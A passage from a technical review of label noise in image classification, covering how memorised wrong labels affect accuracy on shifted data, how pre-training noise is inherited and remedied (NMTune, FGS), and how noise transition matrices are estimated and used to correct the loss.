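| Nuisance features used ($m$) | Average push ($\tau\gamma m$) | Push minus $C$ | Spread ($\sigma M\sqrt{m}$) | $\Gamma$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 1.00 | 32 | Nearly 1 |

With 20 nuisance features, the average push is only just large enough to cancel the highest score, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With 30, at least 81% of shifts change the prediction, and with 100, almost all do.

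These figures apply to images that the classifier assigns to the positive class. A shift that lowers every score makes images of the negative class less likely to be misclassified. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier makes no mistakes before the shift, the bound on its overall OOD error is half as large, or about 0.41 with 30 nuisance features.

Memorising wrong labels can increase both $m$ and $\tau$, so label noise matters even though it does not appear in the formula. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for the linear model that fits every label with the smallest possible weights. Under certain conditions on the noise, at least one of the model's nuisance weights is likely to be large.

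### Whether more data helps

At a fixed noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels. At 20%, 300 images include about 60 errors and 3,000 include about 600. Fitting the extra errors can require larger weights on more nuisance features.

ID accuracy can still improve, because the larger set also gives a better estimate of the signal. On new ID images, the nuisance features vary randomly around zero, so their effects on the score partly cancel and the total effect grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. When a shift moves all of them against the weights, the total effect grows as $m$ because nothing cancels.

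Sanyal and colleagues showed this in a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. They moved each nuisance feature by an average of 0.25 in the direction that lowered the score. This is less than the feature's normal standard deviation of about 0.32, so no single feature would look unusual. But if a classifier gave 100 of these features equal weights, their total would shift by about eight times its normal standard deviation. Larger training sets raised both ID and OOD accuracy when the labels were clean, but raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped.

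Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, reached the opposite conclusion about more data. They also studied a linear classifier that can memorise wrong labels, but asked when it will rely on a spurious cue instead of the real feature. Suppose the cue matches the true class in 90% of 1,000 training images. With clean labels, a classifier that uses the real feature memorises nothing, while one that uses the cue has to memorise 100 exceptions. If 25% of the labels are then flipped at random, the first classifier has to memorise 250 labels and the second about 300, so the real feature's advantage shrinks from 100 labels to 50.

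In general, with $n$ images, a noise rate of $\eta$ and a cue that matches the true class in a share $r$ of images, the advantage is

$$n(1-r)(1-2\eta)$$

Training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised label requires extra weight. Noise therefore makes training relatively more likely to rely on the cue. But the real feature's advantage grows with the amount of training data, $n$. In Qiao and Low's simulation, larger training sets reduced the error on all groups of test data despite the noise.

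The two results differ because they concern different shifts. Qiao and Low changed how often the cue matched the class but not the nuisance features, so the weights that memorised errors still averaged out. Sanyal and colleagues moved the nuisance features against those weights. More noisy data may therefore help when the backgrounds change and hurt when many small details change together in an unfavourable direction.

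### How realistic the assumptions are

The condition on the direction of the shift is the hardest to justify. In their simulation, Sanyal and colleagues examined the trained weights and then built a shift to oppose them, much as an attacker would. Night-time or fog does not depend on a particular network's weights. If the 100 nuisance features in the worked example each moved up or down by one unit at random, their effects would mostly cancel. Together they would typically change the score by about 1 in either direction, too little to overturn a score of 2.

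Sanyal and colleagues reply that the shift need not oppose the weights exactly. In their simulation, ID and OOD accuracy remained negatively related when the shift was up to about 45 degrees away from direct opposition. The relation became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees, where the shift neither opposes nor supports the weights. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is usually close to 90 degrees from any given one.

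A spurious cue is a more natural explanation for a reversal. If a network has learned to associate Asia with military facilities, its regional weights become consistently wrong when that pairing is removed. This may be why Sanyal and colleagues found a reversal in two image sets with built-in cues, but almost no relation when they removed the cue from the satellite images. Their results are therefore better evidence about noise combined with a spurious cue than about noise on its own.

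Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, found that a shift can make memorised noise harm predictions even if the shift does not target the model's weights. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Their training data vary a lot in a few major directions, which carry most of the signal, and only slightly in many minor ones. A model can fit the noise exactly by spreading it across the minor directions, where it has little effect on new predictions. The effect stays small after a shift as long as the total variation in the minor directions does not grow much.

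If the test data vary much more in the minor directions, the memorised noise starts to matter. Tang and colleagues give an example using ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. Its extra error shrinks at a rate of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, when the test data do not vary in the minor directions, but no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ after such a shift. A hundredfold increase in data would then reduce the extra error about tenfold at best, instead of a hundredfold. A method that first discarded the minor directions kept the faster rate.

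The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues also requires small margins, meaning that no image's score can be too far above zero. In the worked example with 100 nuisance features, the shift lowers scores by 10 on average, so the prediction for an image with a score of 15 would usually stay the same. Real classifiers have a mix of large and small margins, so a shift would change only some of their predictions. The theorem also assumes that the shift leaves the signal features unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation for a change of background but a poor one for blur or an overhead view, which change how the object itself looks.

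Both image experiments used artificial label noise, but human errors depend on the image, as Wei and colleagues found with CIFAR-10N. A network could fit some human errors by learning a shared pattern, such as a tendency to label trucks seen from the front "automobile", and might need fewer nuisance features to do so. It is therefore an open question whether human errors also reverse the relation.

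### Tests on photographs

Qiao and Low also measured how label noise affects networks trained on photographs with strong spurious cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They fine-tuned a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. With 10% of the training labels flipped, this accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4%. On CelebA, a set of portraits in which hair colour is associated with gender, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 63.1%.

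These drops are much larger than the noise rate, but they do not show a reversal, because Qiao and Low did not test whether networks with higher ID accuracy did worse. Label noise can evidently seriously harm accuracy on unusual combinations before a network memorises every wrong label. Qiao and Low observed less memorisation on Waterbirds than their theory might suggest, and they attribute this to pre-training, which reduces the number of training steps a network needs.

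Reducing memorisation did not reliably improve accuracy on shifted images either. Qiao and Low tried invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours features which work equally well across several groups of training images. On coloured digits with 25% label noise, it memorised far fewer wrong labels than ordinary training, and at high noise rates it was more accurate on the shifted digits. But on Waterbirds with 10% noise, its accuracy for the worst group was 58.8%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary training.

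### Reversals without added noise

Reversals can also have causes other than label noise. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues reported negative relations between ID and OOD performance on several real-world datasets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for reversals inside test sets whose overall results follow the usual line in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD images each one classified correctly. They then searched for the images on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse.

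On chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 0.86 across the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images. On wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 images (16%). On a set of sketches, only about 6% of the images formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

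Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation using another, because a search for negative correlations might pick up chance patterns in the data. On the X-rays, the reversal persisted when the two groups had different architectures, although its strength changed. The images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the search was not just finding difficult or mislabelled test images.

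The reversal did not appear in vision-language models that classified the images without further training. Their accuracies on the ID images and the selected OOD images were positively correlated on all five datasets with reported results, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because these models, like CLIP in the Spawrious test, were not trained specifically on the ID images.

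The usual linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy may also partly reflect the choice of test sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) identifies when a shift will expose a model's reliance on spurious cues, and shows that the relationship disappears in those cases. Most of the leading OOD datasets it examines still show the relationship, which suggests that their shifts do not make the cues misleading enough to expose this reliance. A classifier trained on noisy labels could therefore do well on a popular OOD benchmark and still fail on images where a familiar cue points to the wrong class.

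## Label errors in the pre-training data

Many classifiers start from a model that someone else has already trained, or "pre-trained", on a large general dataset, often gathered from the web. The user then adapts the model to a smaller "downstream" task. Even if the downstream labels are all correct, the pre-training labels may contain errors that the user can neither see nor fix. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "catastrophic inheritance" for the harm that flawed pre-training data cause downstream.

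### Pre-training with known amounts of noise

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), Chen, Wang and colleagues measured this harm by pre-training copies of a 50-layer ResNet on the same images with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% added noise. Their follow-up, *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), extended the study to a larger network and more adaptation methods.

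Chen and colleagues trained some copies on the labels of ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, after adding uniform noise to them. They trained other copies on image-text pairs, as CLIP does. These pairs have no class labels, so they added noise by swapping the texts of randomly chosen pairs. For the image-text training, the ResNet-50 used YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million pairs. The larger network, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, used YFCC15M and a second collection, CC12M, about 27 million pairs in all.

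Chen and colleagues then adapted every copy to downstream tasks without adding noise to the labels. They used linear probing and full fine-tuning on both networks. On the ViT they also used LoRA, which inserts small trainable modules into a frozen network.

The in-distribution (ID) tests used 14 datasets, including pictures of flowers, cars and pets and satellite images of land, with training and test images taken from the same dataset. The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests used DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes in several styles. Models were trained on either photographs or sketches and tested on the other styles, including paintings and clip art. The image-text models were also trained on ImageNet and tested on six shifted sets, such as ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. All the OOD images therefore belong to known classes.

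### Small gains on familiar images, losses on shifted ones

The table gives the change in average accuracy under linear probing, in percentage points, compared with the copy that had no added noise.

| Network and pre-training data | ID, 5% noise | OOD, 5% noise | ID, 30% noise | OOD, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | +0.59 | −0.41 | −2.11 | −2.12 |
| ResNet-50, image-text pairs | +0.84 | −0.87 | −1.51 | −3.82 |
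| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | +0.72 | −1.85 | −2.66 | −5.63 |
| ViT-B/16, image-text pairs | +0.27 | −1.83 | −1.92 | −6.02 |

With 5% noise, all four models did slightly better on ID tasks and worse on OOD tasks, a mild case of the reversed relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Both accuracies fell with 30% noise. The ID gain is surprising because 5% noise made the models worse at ImageNet itself. For example, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels dropped from 79.96% to 79.18%.

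The OOD loss is better supported than the ID gain. It appeared in all four models at every noise rate, and it generally grew with the noise. The ID gain was under one point and became a loss by 10% noise in two of the four models. Chen and colleagues repeated the adaptation with three random seeds, but this does not measure how much two pre-training runs would differ by chance. The ID gain also depended on the final classifier. When they added a small two-layer network before the final layer of the ResNet-50, the advantage of 5% noise shrank to 0.01 points for ImageNet pre-training and 0.08 for YFCC15M.

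These differences also indicate how much perfect relabelling could help. Correcting every added error before pre-training would raise OOD accuracy under linear probing by 0.4 to 1.9 points if 5% of the labels were wrong, and by 2.1 to 6.0 points if 30% were.

Full fine-tuning usually made the differences smaller. With 5% pre-training noise, it reduced the OOD loss to between 0.16 and 0.67 points. Chen and colleagues concluded that the inherited effects fade as adaptation changes more of the weights. This does not fit one of their results, in which the ViT's OOD accuracy with 30% noise in the ImageNet labels fell by 5.6 points under linear probing, 7.6 under full fine-tuning and 10.2 under LoRA.

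That ViT's accuracy also fell sharply on ImageNet, from 78.70% to 68.12%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 79.96% to 73.11%. Chen and colleagues describe the ViT as less robust to noise, but the training recipes also differed. Only the ResNet's recipe included label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the recorded class below 1 and so weakens a wrong label's effect on training.

### What noise does to the features

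A pre-trained network turns each image into a vector of $D$ numbers, its features, and a linear probe sees nothing else. Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of the OOD loss in these vectors. They passed $M$ downstream images through each network and stacked the vectors into a matrix $F$ with $M$ rows and $D$ columns. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three parts:

$$F = U\Sigma V^\top$$

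The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the feature space. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_D$, which measure how far the feature vectors extend along each direction. If $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the rest, the spectrum is steep and the feature vectors lie mostly along one direction. If the values are similar, the spectrum is flat and the vectors are spread over many directions.

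With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ as each direction's share of the total, Chen and colleagues define two measures:

$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{LSVR} = -\log p_1$$

SVE, the singular value entropy, is higher for a flatter spectrum. LSVR, the largest singular value ratio, is the negative natural logarithm of the largest value's share of the total, so it rises as that share shrinks. For example, singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give an SVE of 0.94 and an LSVR of 0.36. The flatter set 4, 2, 2 and 2 gives 1.33 and 0.92.

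Both measures rose as Chen and colleagues added noise. They attribute this to the network needing extra directions to fit wrong labels, because it has to separate images it would otherwise represent similarly. A few extra directions help on ID tasks by giving the downstream classifier more features, but with more noise, the extra directions mostly encode the errors. The strongest direction's share also shrinks, and earlier research on adapting models between image styles had linked the strongest directions to features that transfer. For instance, a direction that encodes an outline shared by photographs and sketches would be useful for both, so weakening it would harm OOD accuracy.

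The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. SVE kept rising while ID accuracy first rose and then fell, so SVE alone cannot distinguish useful new features from memorised errors. Adding the small two-layer network generally improved ID results even though it often lowered SVE, the opposite of what a simple link between the two would predict. The largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, may also partly measure what all the images have in common, because the definition uses the raw features without subtracting their average.

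### NMTune: reshaping the features without changing labels

If noise harms a model by distorting its features, reshaping them might undo the damage with no relabelling at all. Chen and colleagues designed a method called NMTune to do this. It keeps the pre-trained network frozen and passes its features $F$ through the two-layer network, which outputs new features $Z$ for the final classifier. Training on the downstream task minimises

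$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{COV}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SVD}}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. The other terms work as follows:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \left\| F/\|F\|_2 - Z/\|Z\|_2 \right\|_2^2$ penalises new features that differ from the original ones after both have been scaled to the same size. It preserves what the network learned in pre-training.
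- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{COV}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i\neq j}[C(Z)]_{ij}^2$, where $C(Z)$ is the covariance matrix of the new features, penalises pairs of features that rise and fall together. With less duplication, the features spread over more directions, which raises SVE.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SVD}} = -\sigma_1/\sum_j \sigma_j$, computed on $Z$, rewards a larger share for the strongest direction. Its purpose is to improve transfer to shifted images.

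The last two terms pull the spectrum different ways, but they can coexist, because features can be uncorrelated and still differ greatly in size.

Chen and colleagues tested NMTune on five public models whose pre-training data probably contain many errors. Two of the models were pre-trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion image-text pairs from the web. In the table, "extra layers" means the same two-layer network trained without the three penalties.

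| Pre-trained model | ID, linear probe | ID, extra layers | ID, NMTune | OOD, linear probe | OOD, extra layers | OOD, NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 76.7% | 76.9% | 77.6% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-152x2 | 77.5% | 77.6% | 78.4% | 40.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| Swin-L | 81.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L (LAION-2B) | 88.9% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
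| ViT-L (LAION-2B) | 86.9% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 66.9% | 69.5% | 70.5% |

Compared with linear probing, NMTune raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points on ID tasks and 2.6 on OOD tasks. More than half of the OOD gain came from the extra layers alone. The three penalties added about 1.1 points on each kind of task.

A general improvement is different from a repair. If NMTune specifically undid the effects of noise, it should help noisy models more than clean ones. Chen and colleagues' own ablation, in which they switched the penalties on and off, suggests otherwise. It gives these ID accuracies for the ResNet-50:

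| Pre-training noise | ImageNet, extra layers | ImageNet, NMTune | YFCC15M, extra layers | YFCC15M, NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.96% | 75.06% | 66.11% | 67.34% |
| 5% | 73.97% | 74.87% | 66.19% | 67.44% |
| 10% | 73.13% | 74.27% | 65.93% | 66.95% |

The clean models gained 1.10 and 1.23 points, about as much as the noisy ones. The gap between the clean model and the one with 10% noise barely changed for ImageNet and grew from 0.18 to 0.39 points for YFCC15M. The NMTune results are therefore better evidence that reshaping features improves a classifier than that it removes the harm caused by label noise in pre-training.

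Used alone, the covariance penalty raised ID accuracy the most. On the clean ImageNet model, the penalty on the largest singular value lowered accuracy by 1.75 points when used alone but raised it by 0.32 points when added to the other two. This ablation covered only ID tasks, so the singular value penalty, which is meant to help on shifted images, has not been tested separately on them. NMTune also did worse than plain linear probing on one ID dataset, Caltech101, with most of the public models. Chen and colleagues suggest that some datasets may need several strong directions instead of one.

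### Directions as well as sizes

Singular values measure how much the features vary but not in which directions. A 2026 paper, *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks*, argues that NMTune's account overlooks these directions. It reports that even mild pre-training noise clearly rotates the strongest directions but hardly changes their singular values. If the strongest direction points the wrong way, increasing its share may not help.

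The paper measures the rotation as the angle between the features of a model trained on clean labels and those of a model trained on noisy labels. This requires the clean-label model for comparison, which users of public models do not have. It also requires a baseline, because networks trained on the same clean labels from different random initializations can also have differently oriented features.

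The proposed remedy, Feature Geometry Stabilization (FGS), also leaves the labels unchanged. It randomly perturbs the features during training and penalises changes in their direction. It adds a penalty based on the variance and activation of the features, and a distillation term to keep the features consistent.

FGS follows NMTune's protocol, with the same two-layer network and DomainNet images, but uses eight of the 14 ID datasets. The paper also combines FGS with full fine-tuning. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on sketches. The ID column gives results on new sketches, and the OOD column averages the results on clip art, paintings and photographs.

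| Pre-training noise | ID, full fine-tuning | ID, with FGS | OOD, full fine-tuning | OOD, with FGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.3% | 66.7% | 32.1% | 35.4% |
| 5% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 66.9% | 31.9% | 35.1% |

FGS added 1.3 to 1.9 points on ID images and about 3 points on OOD images. As with NMTune, the model pre-trained on clean labels gained about as much on OOD images as the models pre-trained on noisy labels. The noise had done little harm for FGS to correct in this setting, since full fine-tuning alone gave nearly the same OOD accuracy at all three noise rates.

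Full fine-tuning seems to hide the effect of noise partly by overwriting the pre-trained features, including useful ones. In *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks*, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on clean data and adapted with FGS was 66.7% accurate on sketches and 33.6% on photographs when all its weights were trainable. With the pre-trained network frozen, one version scored 56.5% on sketches but 48.4% on photographs. Noise in the pre-training data still lowered the frozen version's average accuracy on the three shifted styles, from 39.1% without noise to 36.2% with 20% noise, so FGS did not restore the accuracy of a model pre-trained on clean data.

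It is hard to say how much FGS improves on NMTune. With Swin-L trained on sketches, NMTune averaged 55.7% on the other styles, and FGS combined with LoRA averaged 64.3%. But LoRA alone reached 59.7%, so much of that lead came from letting the network's weights change.

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) provides only indirect support for the emphasis on directions. It found that the main directions of a pre-trained model's weight matrices stayed stable during fine-tuning on correct CIFAR-10 labels but quickly lost alignment when the labels were shuffled. The support is indirect because the study examined weights and completely random fine-tuning labels, not features and mild pre-training noise.

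Sun, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the damage in a third way in *From Pretraining to Pathology*. They pre-trained models on ImageNet with up to 30% noise and used linear probing on three medical image datasets, including chest X-rays. Noise made the distribution of feature values less skewed and reduced its kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. All three descriptions could be true of the same network, and none yet establishes which change causes the loss of accuracy.

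### How closely the added noise resembles web data

Human labelling errors are concentrated among similar classes and depend on the image, as CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M show. This might make them less harmful than uniform noise, because a network that confuses two terrier breeds can still learn what a dog looks like, or more harmful, because the network can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a real pattern.

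Swapped captions are an equally rough imitation of real caption errors. A swapped caption usually has nothing to do with its picture, whereas a caption from the web may be vague, incomplete or about something outside the frame. The models with 0% added noise also learned from whatever errors ImageNet and the image-text collections already contained, so the experiments measure the effect of adding noise to data that already had an unknown amount.

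Chen and colleagues also tested a less uniform kind of noise by mislabelling only ImageNet images from classes related to those in CIFAR-100, at rates of up to 10%. OOD accuracy fell again. Slight noise still helped on unrelated ID tasks, but on related ones the benefit ended at a lower noise rate. The repeated OOD result makes the finding more credible, although the errors were still artificial and did not reflect how people confuse classes.

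Evidence from real web data is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that CLIP trained on LAION-2B performs only as well as CLIP trained on the 400 million more carefully cleaned pairs that OpenAI used. But the two collections also differ in size and content, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wrong captions. None of the five public models has a counterpart trained on clean data, so their results can show whether NMTune helps but not how much harm the original errors did. The largest controlled experiment used 27 million pairs, little more than 1% of LAION-2B's size.

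## Estimating which classes are confused: the transition matrix

NMTune and FGS reshape a network's features without using information about which classes the labels confuse, though that information can help. If annotators often label huskies as wolves but never as foxes, an image labelled "wolf" may show a husky, but one labelled "fox" does not. A transition matrix gives the probability of each such confusion, and a training method can use these probabilities to correct the loss or the labels.

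### From true classes to recorded labels

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, define each entry of the matrix $T$ as

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{recorded class } j \mid \text{true class } i)$$

Row $i$ gives the probability of each label that an image of true class $i$ can receive, so its entries sum to one. The matrix below is an invented example with three animal classes.

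| True class | Recorded "husky" | Recorded "wolf" | Recorded "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wolf | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose a photograph $x$ is unclear, and the animal in it is a husky with probability 0.6, a wolf with probability 0.3 and a fox with probability 0.1. An annotator could record "wolf" because the animal is a husky and the annotator made a mistake, because it is a wolf and the annotator was right, or because it is a fox and the annotator made a mistake. Adding up these cases gives

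$$P(\text{recorded } j \mid x) = \sum_i P(\text{recorded } j \mid \text{true } i, x)\,P(\text{true } i \mid x) = \sum_i T_{ij}\,P(\text{true } i \mid x)$$

The first step is ordinary probability. The second replaces the chance of a mistake on this photograph with the chance for the whole class, which is correct only if the noise is class-conditional. If $p$ is the list of true-class probabilities and $q$ the list of recorded-label probabilities, the result is

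$$q = T^\top p$$

For the photograph, the probability of "wolf" is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.34. The full list $q$ is (0.57, 0.34, 0.09).

Relabelling needs the reverse probability, the chance that an image labelled "wolf" really shows a husky. If the three classes are equally common, this is the husky entry in the "wolf" column divided by the column's total, or 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.2. The reverse probability depends on the class frequencies as well as $T$. If 60% of the animals were huskies, 30% wolves and 10% foxes, it would rise to 0.12/0.34, or about 0.35.

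### Correcting the loss

Ordinary training on noisy labels makes a network predict the recorded label. If the training set has enough unmistakable huskies and 20% of them are labelled "wolf", the network with the lowest loss would output 0.8 for husky and 0.2 for wolf on such images. Patrini and colleagues describe two ways to use $T$ so that the network learns the true class instead.

Forward correction changes the prediction. The network outputs its probabilities $p$ for the true classes, and training multiplies them by $T^\top$ before comparing them with the recorded label. The loss for recorded class $j$ becomes

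$$-\log \sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i$$

Suppose the network gives a clear photograph of a husky a probability of 0.95 for husky and 0.05 for wolf, but the label is "wolf". The ordinary loss has a slope of 0.95 with respect to the husky score, so training on this label lowers the score sharply. Forward correction reduces the slope to 0.11, because the matrix accounts for huskies sometimes being labelled "wolf". Averaged over such photographs, 80% of which are labelled "husky" and 20% "wolf", the ordinary loss lowers the husky score, while the corrected loss still raises it slightly.

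Backward correction changes the loss. It computes the ordinary loss for every possible label and multiplies the resulting list by the inverse matrix $T^{-1}$. In the example, with $\ell$ for the ordinary loss, the corrected losses for the labels "husky" and "wolf" are

$$1.4\,\ell_{\text{husky}} - 0.4\,\ell_{\text{wolf}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.6\,\ell_{\text{husky}} + 1.6\,\ell_{\text{wolf}}$$

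A true husky receives the first loss 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The wolf terms cancel in the average, which leaves exactly $\ell_{\text{husky}}$, the loss a correct label would have given. Individual corrected losses can be negative. If the network outputs 0.7 for husky and 0.2 for wolf, the corrected loss for the label "husky" is about −0.14.

Patrini and colleagues proved that forward and backward correction both have the same best classifier as training on clean labels, provided that $T$ is correct and invertible and the data are unlimited. Backward correction has the stronger guarantee, since its average loss on noisy labels equals the average loss on clean labels for every prediction, not only at the optimum.

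In practice it often does worse, and the inverse may be one reason. Suppose annotators can barely tell huskies from wolves, so they label 52% of each correctly and swap the other 48%. The two rows of $T$ are then almost the same, so $T$ is nearly singular, meaning it almost has no inverse. The entries of $T^{-1}$ are 13 and −12. If the recorded labels for an image split evenly, the inverse gives even odds for the true class. If a network misestimates the split as 51% to 49%, the inverse gives 75% to 25%, turning an error of one percentage point into an error of 25. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing $T$ with the identity matrix, which represents error-free labels, before inverting it. This makes the calculation more stable but assumes less noise than there is. Forward correction needs no inverse, but it can't restore the missing information either, so separating two classes that receive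 nearly the same labels still takes a great many images.

In one test, Patrini and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes, for example relabelling trucks as automobiles, cats as dogs and dogs as cats. A 14-layer ResNet scored 57.6% with the ordinary loss. With the true matrix, it scored 75.2% using backward correction and 84.5% using forward correction. Without added noise, it scored 87.8%. These are single runs, but the differences are large.

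Neither guarantee stops a network from memorising, since real datasets are finite. If a network learns to classify one mislabelled husky as a wolf, its forward-corrected loss on that image drops from 1.61 to 0.36. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes stopping training from pushing the loss below a bound set by the noise itself. When 20% of huskies are labelled "wolf", the average loss on unmistakable huskies cannot fall below 0.50 unless the network fits individual errors.

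### Why noisy labels do not determine the matrix

$T$ is usually unknown, and noisy labels alone are not enough to determine it. In the example, the matrix above turns true probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the photograph into recorded-label probabilities of (0.57, 0.34, 0.09). The recorded-label probabilities would be the same if the annotators made no mistakes and the true probabilities were (0.57, 0.34, 0.09).

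*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that a larger sample gives a better estimate of $q$ but cannot determine $T$ and $p$, because many pairs of $T$ and $p$ have the same product. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) makes the same point by splitting the matrix into two factors. If annotators confuse the classes in two stages, a model that treats the first stage as part of the true probabilities and only the second as noise fits the data equally well.

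Every estimator therefore needs something extra, such as a few clean labels or an assumption about the images or the noise. A common assumption is that $T$ is diagonally dominant, which roughly means that the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one. When each image has several labels, correlations between the labels can supply the missing information, and *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses them to identify the matrix.

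### Clean labels and anchor points

The most direct way to estimate the transition matrix $T$ is to have experts check a small set of images and count how often each true class received each label. The checked images must be typical of the rest. If annotators call 20% of huskies wolves, an estimate from 100 checked huskies will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and one from 1,000 by about 1.3. With 1,000 classes, $T$ has a million entries, so many rare mistakes will not appear in a small sample.

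Gold Loss Correction, a method from *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018), makes better use of each clean label. It estimates the transition matrix by training a classifier on the noisy labels and averaging its predictions over the trusted images of each class. The trusted images don't need noisy labels, but the classifier has to predict the noisy labels well.

Patrini and colleagues used clean labels to estimate $T$ for Clothing1M, the clothing pictures labelled by sellers' keywords. A 50-layer ResNet trained on the million noisy labels scored 68.94% with the ordinary loss and 69.84% with forward correction. The same network trained only on the 50,000 clean labels scored 75.19%. Forward correction followed by fine-tuning on the clean labels reached 80.38%, but Patrini and colleagues did not fine-tune the network trained with the ordinary loss, so we don't know how much of this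 gain came from $T$.

An anchor point is an image that certainly belongs to one class. For an unmistakable husky, $p$ is (1, 0, 0), so $q = T^\top p$ is simply the husky row of $T$. Patrini and colleagues' estimator works as follows:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels with the ordinary loss.
2. For each class, find the image to which the network gives the highest probability of that recorded label.
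3. Read the network's full list of probabilities for that image as the row of $T$.

In most of their experiments, they used the image at the 97th percentile instead of the highest-scoring one, so that the estimate depends less on an extreme value.

The method assumes that each class has an image that certainly belongs to it and that the network's probabilities for the noisy labels are accurate. If the chosen "husky" has a 10% chance of being a wolf, the estimated row is (0.75, 0.25, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.2, 0), which exaggerates the noise. A network that has memorised its training labels causes the opposite error. It gives nearly all the probability to the recorded label, so the estimated matrix makes the labels look almost error-free.

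Using the estimated matrix instead of the true one lowered the accuracy of forward correction from 84.5% to 74.8% in the CIFAR-10 test. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, where 60% of the images in every class were relabelled as another class in the same group, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 15.9%, below the 17.1% of ordinary training. Patrini and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for the estimator. The estimator would also fail at this noise level even with more images. When 60% of dolphins are labelled "otter" and only 40% of otters are, the image most likely to have that label is a dolphin, so the estimator uses a dolphin as its anchor for the otter class.

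### T-revision

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) shows that a small error in $T$ can change which class is most probable. In its five-class example, the true matrix gives the fourth class the highest probability, 0.30, and the second class 0.28. After a change to two entries that amounts to 2% of the matrix's total, the third class is most probable at 0.28 and the fourth drops to 0.26.

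The paper's remedy, T-revision, treats the anchor-based estimate as a first draft. It adds a correction $\Delta T$ and learns this correction together with the classifier, using a loss that gives each image the weight

$$\frac{p_j}{\sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i}$$

where $j$ is the recorded class and $T$ includes the correction. The weight compares how likely class $j$ is to be true with how likely it is to be recorded. If the network gives a photograph a 0.95 probability of husky and 0.05 of wolf, a "husky" label has a weight of 1.23 and a "wolf" label only 0.22. A noisy validation set decides when to stop, so T-revision can run without clean labels. It still assumes class-conditional noise and a first draft close enough to improve.

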